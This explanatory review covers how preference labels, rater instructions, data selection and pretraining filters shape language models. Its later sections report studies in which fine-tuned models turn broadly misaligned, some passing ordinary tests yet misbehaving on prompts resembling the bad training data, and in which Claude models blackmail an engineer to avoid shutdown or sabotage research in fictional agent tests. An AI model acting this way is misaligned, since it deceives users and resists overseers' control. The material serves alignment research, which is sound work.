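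There is separate evidence that finer scales help, because they show which preferences are likely to last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which a two-point scale would not have separated from the weak ones.

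The comparison of DPO with GRPO is the hardest to interpret. GRPO needs a score for each new answer the model writes. The paper lists a reward for each human rating, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, but doesn't explain how rewards were assigned to answers that no one had rated. Poor rewards could account for GRPO's small effect.

These effect sizes may not hold outside this experiment. The prompts covered one subject, and the seven models had all either lost their safety training or never had any, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 answers and agreed with the scores 85% of the time.

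### What raters are told to judge

A developer can ask raters for their own opinion or give them a rubric, a written list of criteria. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The paper also notes that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

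Raters who are asked for their opinions may interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The first rater might choose the reply that asks the person leaving their job to sell candles about savings, and the second might choose the reply that praises the plan. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer.

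A rubric can settle disagreements between raters, but its author then makes part of the choice. If the rubric rewards answers that point out risks, the reply about savings will probably win, whoever the raters are. Hiring raters who already agree with the developer has much the same effect. High agreement among such raters is weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer.

Instructions can also accidentally steer labellers towards an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied when people like personalised answers, so its instructions asked for an overall preference and avoided suggesting that more personalisation was better.

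### Preferences that the answers don't offer

Labels can't show whether raters like bullet points if every answer uses them, and they can't show which values raters prefer if every answer reflects the same ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but a model may offer only secular replies. The team found that such gaps are common.

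The survey covered 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between a Llama model's default answer and three hand-picked answers, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The main analysis used two contrasts from international research on values: traditional versus secular, and security versus self-expression.

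People's preferences varied widely in every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Sampling several answers from one model didn't widen the range much. On average, a set of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

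To fix this, the team had the model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

To see whether the variety affected training, the team had GPT-4o label pairs of answers according to a single value, for example by always choosing the more traditional one, and trained two Llama models on the labels. With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the varied answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

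GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment can't show that real users would be happier. But it shows that a one-line prompt to the model that writes the answers can determine whether a preference is learnable. This may also explain part of Ali and colleagues' results. The answers in their study came from deliberately different viewpoints, which gave liberals and conservatives something to disagree about. With four near-identical answers to choose from, the two groups would probably have produced much the same model.

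Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people differ on the same prompt.

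### Noise or information

For decades, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as error and tried to remove it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how many came to see it as useful information, and argues that it is worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself") because it reflects the variety of human values. The argument doesn't cover mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button.

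*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that disagreement between annotators is informative. The researchers examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed on about 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length was a factor in around 40% of the disagreements. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, were a factor in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

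Ordinary reward models don't reflect such disagreement between annotators well. When annotators agreed, a leading reward model of the time gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred. When most of them had called the pair a tie, the figure was still 76%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. These models were less decisive overall, but still treated pairs that annotators disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. Predicting a range of scores for each answer worked better.

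Majority voting can also exaggerate a preference before training begins. In the earlier example, raters preferred an answer that opens with a compliment 69% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.8. If three independent raters vote on each pair, the compliment wins the majority in 77% of pairs and the gap grows to 1.2. With β at 0.5, the trained model would then open with a compliment 90% of the time instead of 80%. Using more raters per pair would make each label look more reliable but exaggerate the preference further.

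Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express a preference. They looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

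These inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering for consistency would also select the strictest raters. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

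Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared different raters, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared raters with themselves, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A rater who answers erratically will also disagree with other raters, and a researcher who later reads the pair of responses may still find a sensible reason for the disagreement. Some of what Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified as taste could therefore be noise. The most direct way to find out is to ask raters the same questions again. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, most strong preferences repeated, but even these failed to repeat about a quarter of the time.

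Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how to handle disagreement between raters depends on the task. Clearer instructions can help when raters disagree about something with a correct answer, but when the task depends on their beliefs and experience, the disagreement is part of what the developer should measure.

Some developers use a reward model to decide which labels to trust. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that two models improved on almost all benchmarks when their training data excluded pairs that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that keeps some labels and reverses others. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. With an older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%, so the method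 depends heavily on the quality of the filter.

Filtering may improve results even when many of the discarded labels are correct. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) trained models on the easier half of a preference dataset and beat several standard methods. Reversing the labels of difficult pairs barely helped, which suggests that many of those labels were correct but the pairs were too hard for the model to learn from. Larger models gained more from difficult pairs. A filter can remove labels that reflect minority tastes along with mistakes, and a general benchmark would not reveal the loss.

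### AI raters with written principles

When a language model does the rating, its instructions are a prompt. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is based on this kind of rating. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers. A rater model is given each pair, marked A and B, along with one of the principles, and chooses between them. The label is the probability it assigns to each option, such as 0.8 for A. In the original work, these labels covered harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

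Changing the principle can reverse the label for the same answers. A rater told to choose the more supportive reply would probably favour the praise for the candle business, while one told to look for overlooked risks would favour the question about savings. Much can depend on the wording. For example, the instructions for social harmony given to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge rewarded leaving users' mistakes uncorrected. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement by settling it in advance.

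*AIR* (2025) compares six prompt formats, which differ in whether the model scores one answer or two, how detailed its guidelines are and whether it must explain its scores. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that models scoring one answer at a time often gave similar answers identical marks, so the researchers showed them two at once. The rubric covered relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position.

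Jin and colleagues compared six AI raters with three doctoral students in computer science on 300 pairs of Chinese answers. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time. The models agreed with the students 74% to 90% of the time, and with each other 90% to 96%. By this measure, a model can replace a person with little loss. But adding more AI raters adds few new opinions, and their high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. The three students are also a very narrow sample of people. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that agreement with people was only 59% to 68% on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by GPT-4.

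Average agreement can also hide whose judgements a model matches. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the spread of ratings from different groups. Comparing only averages would miss some differences between groups. For one comment, four men gave middling ratings while four women split between the extremes, but both groups had the same mean.

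When not told whom to represent, the models gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Ratings from models trained to follow instructions were further from those of Black annotators, by the equivalent of shifting about a fifth of the ratings by one point.

Telling base models to answer as a member of a particular group brought their answers closer to that group's, on average, for every group. The same instruction often made instruction-tuned models less accurate. Telling them to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator moved their ratings further from those of actual Black annotators, by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the ratings by one point. Larger models did not respond better to these instructions.

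The profiles seem to have activated stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments as 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black annotator's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles also tended to raise politeness ratings, which helped only because the models had been rating the emails as less polite than people did.

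In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. Models with seven and eight billion parameters were more confident in these labels than models with one to two billion. Such a label could still be reasonable. In three of the four datasets, each text had fewer than six annotators on average, and they used only 35% to 58% of the available ratings, so another person might well have chosen it. But a developer who keeps only the labels a model is sure of could retain many that none of the original annotators would have given.

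Bias in the judge could also affect Ali and colleagues' results. They found that feedback from White participants produced more emotionally aware models than feedback from Black participants, but they used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were emotionally aware. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which two proprietary models' judgements were also furthest from those of Black annotators. If GPT-4o-mini has the same bias, some of the 0.046 difference may arise because its judgements are closer to White raters' idea of emotional awareness. Having Black and White judges score the same answers would help to test this.

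## Choosing the examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can work with relatively little data. In 2023, a team based mainly at Meta built a competitive chatbot by fine-tuning on about 750,000 tokens, compared with the hundreds of billions that K2's largest model processed.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They wanted varied requests, all answered in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and dropped any written in the first person.

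Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 requests. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their follow-up tests on a smaller model fit it well. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised its share of excellent replies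 in live chats from 45% to 76%, and so few conversations could hardly have taught a model to converse from nothing.

All these tests measured how much people or ChatGPT liked the answers, and style strongly affects such judgements. LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of malicious or toxic requests, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious test requests. When a user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines.

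*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's examples with the same number of examples from a single task. Llama-3 8B did far better at school mathematics after training on 1,000 mathematics problems than on LIMA's set, and the same was true of multi-step questions. The problems may only have brought out skills the model already had, so the result does not refute the hypothesis. But it shows that 1,000 well-written general examples don't bring out everything a model can do. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites s1, a 2025 set of 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, as evidence that, for reasoning, a small set aimed at one task can match or beat a larger general one.

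Later work confirmed that large datasets contain a lot of redundancy. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), training on 70,000 examples chosen from a pool of two million gave results 0.71 percentage points better than training on the whole pool. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that models trained on a chosen 10% of the data did better on nearly every test than models trained on all of it.

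A general assistant still seems to need far more than 1,000 examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose examples for seven tests from a pool of 5.8 million. Seven Llama 2 models, each trained on 10,000 examples chosen for one test, averaged 50.5. A single model trained on 326,000 examples chosen for all seven tests averaged 50.9, about the same as a model trained on the entire pool. A model trained on more than a million chosen examples did better than the one trained on the entire pool.

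### How selection methods work

If a model does better when fine-tuned on selected examples than on the full dataset, that doesn't prove the selection method is any good, because a random subset might do just as well. Selection methods fall into three broad families by what they measure.

Quality scoring gives each example a mark of its own. A developer can ask a stronger model for the mark or calculate it from the loss, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. One widely used score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is

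IFD = loss of the answer given the request / loss of the answer alone

Suppose a model's loss on an answer is 2.0 when the answer appears alone and 0.8 when it follows the request. The ratio of the second loss to the first is 0.4, so the request made the answer much easier to predict. A ratio of 0.9 would mean the request hardly helped. The method keeps pairs with high ratios, on the theory that the model has more to learn from them than from pairs with low ratios.

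Diversity sampling is meant to cover many kinds of request. The simplest version draws equal numbers of examples from each source. More elaborate versions compute an embedding for each example and give less weight to examples with many close neighbours, which are often near-duplicates.

If the developer knows what the model will be used for, the selection can also take that into account. Ivison and colleagues' method, RDS+, works like this:

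1. The developer collects some tens or hundreds of sample questions, with answers, from the target task.
2. The model reads every sample and every candidate, and the program averages its hidden states for each one, with weights that depend on a token's position.
3. The program measures how similar each candidate is to each sample.
4. The samples take turns. Each gets the most similar candidate left in the pool, until the training set is full.

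Taking turns prevents one common type of question from filling the whole training set.

Influence estimates ask how training on a candidate would change the model. Let G_p be the gradient of the loss on candidate p, and G_q the gradient of the loss on a target question q. One training step on p, with learning rate η, changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG_p. To a first approximation, the loss on the target question then changes by

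L_q(θ − ηG_p) − L_q(θ) ≈ −η G_q · G_p

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on p should help with q. For example, a model might have only two weights, a target gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01. One training step on a candidate with gradient (1, 1) would lower the target loss by about 0.03, while a step on one with gradient (−1, 1) would raise it by about 0.01.

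The best-known method of this kind, LESS, compares only the directions of the gradients, because their size depends partly on the length of the answer. It also compresses the gradients and averages the comparison over several points in training. In Zhang, Wong and colleagues' tests, calculating a gradient for every candidate used at least 97% of the total computing for LESS, including the fine-tuning. Their version uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, which needs about a tenth of the computation and gave similar scores.

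### Comparison with random selection

Ivison and colleagues compared these methods with random selection at equal size. The table gives average scores over the seven tests.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000, one test at a time | 10,000 from 5.8 million, one test at a time | 326,000 from 5.8 million, all tests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal numbers per source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
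| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive | too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Both quality scores did worse than a random draw, while drawing equally from each source improved results without requiring extra resources. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) likewise found that nearly all methods in which a model scores its own data struggled to beat random selection on two datasets of around a million examples, and that diversity mattered more than quality.

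The averages don't show how much IFD's results depended on the task. In the largest experiment, the model trained on IFD's selection scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, against 43.2 for the balanced random draw. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, it scored 17.0 against 87.9. A researcher who ran only the chat test would have concluded that IFD was an excellent measure of quality. LIMA's evidence also came from judgements of chat answers.

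RDS+ has an advantage over the quality scores because it uses sample questions from the tests. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those samples with real users' chats, its average in the largest experiment fell from 50.9 to 47.8, barely above the balanced random draw. Samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, gave 50.4. But with a newer pool and Llama 3.1, the Arena Hard samples gave 67.3, well below the 74.7 for a balanced random draw. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the developer knowing what the model will have to do. RDS+ also takes computing time that a developer could use to train on more random examples, and it made better use of that time only with about 326,000 examples or more.

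In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that LESS was the only one of three representations whose similarity scores reliably predicted the loss on the target task, but a lower loss did not always produce a higher test score. When they trained on the 500 candidates closest to the target, an ordinary text-embedding model chose better examples than LESS for four of five tasks, even though the resulting loss was much higher. Targeted methods usually beat random selection when the training set was small, but the gap narrowed as the set grew, and the best method depended on the pool of candidates.

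Selection helps more when most of the pool is irrelevant. Zhang, Wong and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on a mixture in which only 11.8% of the problems came from the target task, an arithmetic puzzle. When they chose problems by influence, the model needed 70% fewer steps to match the final accuracy it reached with random selection.

### Insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

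Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching version had the same answers as the harmful dataset, so the flaws in the code can't explain the effect by themselves. Betley and colleagues reasoned that an assistant that supplies flawed code on request need not be malicious, while one that inserts it without telling the user probably is.

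The measured size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread.

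The format of the question also matters. Betley and colleagues noticed that their insecure-code model misbehaved more when a question looked like a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues then varied the questions they gave to models that looked safe in ordinary tests. They told the model to put its answer in a Python string, mentioned preparing materials for a class, or set the question at sea.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, ordinary question | Misaligned answers, question resembling the training data |
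|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% ("bored on a road trip") | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |

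The teaching version was therefore less harmless than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned when a class was mentioned. A developer who mixes a few bad examples into a large, clean dataset could easily get a model that passes every standard test but behaves badly on prompts that resemble those examples.

### Why it spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

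They then compared the model's activations before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder to break them into features. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, had become more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars makes a malicious character more prominent, because doing so raises the probability of that advice, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too. Each training example serves as evidence about who is speaking, much as persona examples in the context do in Bigelow and colleagues' account.

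A small amount of good data nearly eliminated the misalignment when models were tested with ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of good health advice. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models with questions in a coding format, they still found traces of misalignment after 10,000 good examples. The question format also affects estimates of how much bad data is dangerous. Wang and colleagues found misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, while Dubiński and colleagues, using the coding format, found it in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code.

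### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and got the same result. But of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code in both training runs. Larger models were more susceptible. Misalignment appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it and kept 93% of the coding skill on average. That test had the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' test, because under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

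Size seems less important in other studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets, although with only one training run per combination. The type of data may matter more. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, but none were after training on insecure code.

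*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples, and recommends controlling for properties such as answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) could not distinguish the insecure version from the teaching version by misalignment rate, and cites another study in which the teaching version was significantly worse than the original model. The effect does occur in GPT-4o and several other models, but the misalignment rate from one dataset poorly predicts the rate from another.

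In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence estimates to find which bad examples make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions misaligned. They computed the target gradient from the model's own answers to those questions, weighting each answer by how misaligned it was. They then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model, 12 times for each condition.

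Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55% because the remaining examples were worse on average. A classifier that rates the harmfulness of text predicted some of this, but less well.

The estimates were more useful for ranking examples than for making the data safe. Even a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, misaligned the model as much as the full set did. The rankings also transferred only partly between models, so a developer can't reliably use one model's list of dangerous examples to clean the data for another.

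### Teaching good conduct

The effects of good examples might spread as widely as those of bad ones. Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests where they acted as agents with a goal to protect. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of examples for correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

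| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, where it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

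To get the explanations, the team added an instruction to the system prompt while a model wrote the answers, then deleted the instruction before training. For the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why.

Fine-tuning on the advice reached the same result as the largest set of dilemmas with about a 28th of the data. Without the rewrite, however, the advice worked no better than the plain dilemmas, so the subject of the examples mattered less than that comparison suggests. On these tests, most of the improvement came from the content of the answers, especially the reasons they included.

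The subject of the training examples mattered more for how widely the improvement generalised. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had used the test-like dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

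Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also generalised. It reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change which values a model learns from the same fine-tuning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

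The persona explanation suggests why plain good examples might generalise less than bad ones. Almost any character would decline to commit blackmail, so an example of an assistant declining is weak evidence about its character, whereas writing insecure code that nobody requested is strong evidence. A refusal is more informative if the assistant also gives its reasons. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Kutasov and colleagues' results.

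Kutasov and colleagues' success was not typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's team had experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were several generations old by then. The team also warned that its methods might work less well as models grew more capable.

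## Choosing the documents for pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that already has tendencies learned from its pretraining documents. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers write programs to choose which documents to keep.

### From web pages to training text

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for this process. Beam is the AI company's first model with downloadable weights, and it was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The web text went through six steps:

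1. A parser turned 245 billion web pages into plain text. Reflection wrote its own parser because open-source ones often corrupt or drop formulas and code.
2. A program removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents.
3. Small classifiers sorted the documents into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages.
4. Within each group, another program removed near-copies.
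5. Simple rules removed more documents, using signals such as a document's length and the average length of its words.
6. Quality classifiers scored most of the remaining text, and Reflection dropped documents with low scores.

The table shows how many trillion tokens remained after each step. It leaves out other languages, which Reflection processed separately.

| Step | General English | Science and engineering | Code | Mathematics | Total |
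|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 100.8 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 111.0 |
| Removing near-copies | 47.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 52.7 |
| Rules | 14.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 19.5 |
| Quality classifiers | 6.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

Reflection sorted the pages by subject before filtering them because the usual filtering rules work poorly on technical writing. Those rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the technical web text that Beam eventually used. Only about 7% of the general English text survived Reflection's filtering, compared with a third of the science and engineering text.

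To find better rules, Reflection had a language model score a sample of documents from 0 to 4, and then measured each rule's efficiency:

e = (q₁ − q₀) / r

Here q₀ is the average score before applying the rule, q₁ is the average score of the text it keeps, and r is the fraction of text it removes. A rule that removes 20% of the text and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.8 has an efficiency of 1.5. Deleting documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

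The developer then mixes the sources and decides how often to train the model on each one. Code made up 27% of Beam's distinct tokens but 35% of the tokens it was trained on, because the average code token was used 2.3 times. Many developers also add synthetic text, as the K2 Team did on a very large scale. Some of it is new, and some is web text that a model has rewritten.

### How much a better filter is worth

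To build its main quality classifier, Reflection wrote a prompt about what makes a document good. A strong language model used the prompt to label several hundred thousand documents, and Reflection then trained a small classifier to predict those labels. The prompt therefore influenced which documents another model was trained on.

Reflection compared its classifier with the one from DCLM, a widely used open dataset. Both classifiers ranked the same English web pages, and Reflection trained a series of models of increasing size using each ranking. It kept everything else the same, including how often it repeated the best pages.

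Reflection reports the result as compute efficiency instead of accuracy. It first fits a curve to the baseline models:

L = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss on text held back from training, C is the computing used, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing was used. Compute efficiency is the computing that the baseline would need to reach the new model's loss, divided by the computing that the new model used. Reflection's classifier scored 1.35 on general web text, so models trained with DCLM's ranking would need 35% more computing to predict that text equally well. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise.

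A large saving in computing can correspond to a small change in loss. If b were −0.1, for example, cutting the reducible part of the loss, L − c, by 3% would take about 36% more computing. The gain applies only to general English web text, which made up 35% of Beam's training. Reflection assembled the test text itself, which may have favoured its own classifier.

The best filter also depends on the size of the training run. When Reflection divided the English text into 20 equal tiers by quality, its smallest models did best when trained on the top three tiers, and its largest test models did best on the top six. Reflection kept nine tiers for the final model, Beam. A long run has to repeat a small pool of text many times, and a model learns less from repeated text. A filter chosen in small experiments could therefore easily be too strict for the final model.

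### Documents about AI

Reflection designed its quality filters to improve Beam's abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research tested whether the choice of documents also affects how a model behaves. The web contains many stories and research papers about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might behave the same way when told it is an AI. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

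The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model received ordinary data. Another received data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots.

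The filter was deliberately broad. For instance, it deleted any document that named HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The deleted midtraining text included part of a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The researchers replaced the deleted text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

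The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The researchers held back the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks.

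| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. On the article questions, the documents about aligned AIs shifted the log-odds by 2.1, compared with 0.6 for filtering. One likely reason is that the filtered model had seen almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Many of the added documents described an AI considering the misaligned option and rejecting it, so the model learned about both the option and the expected response.

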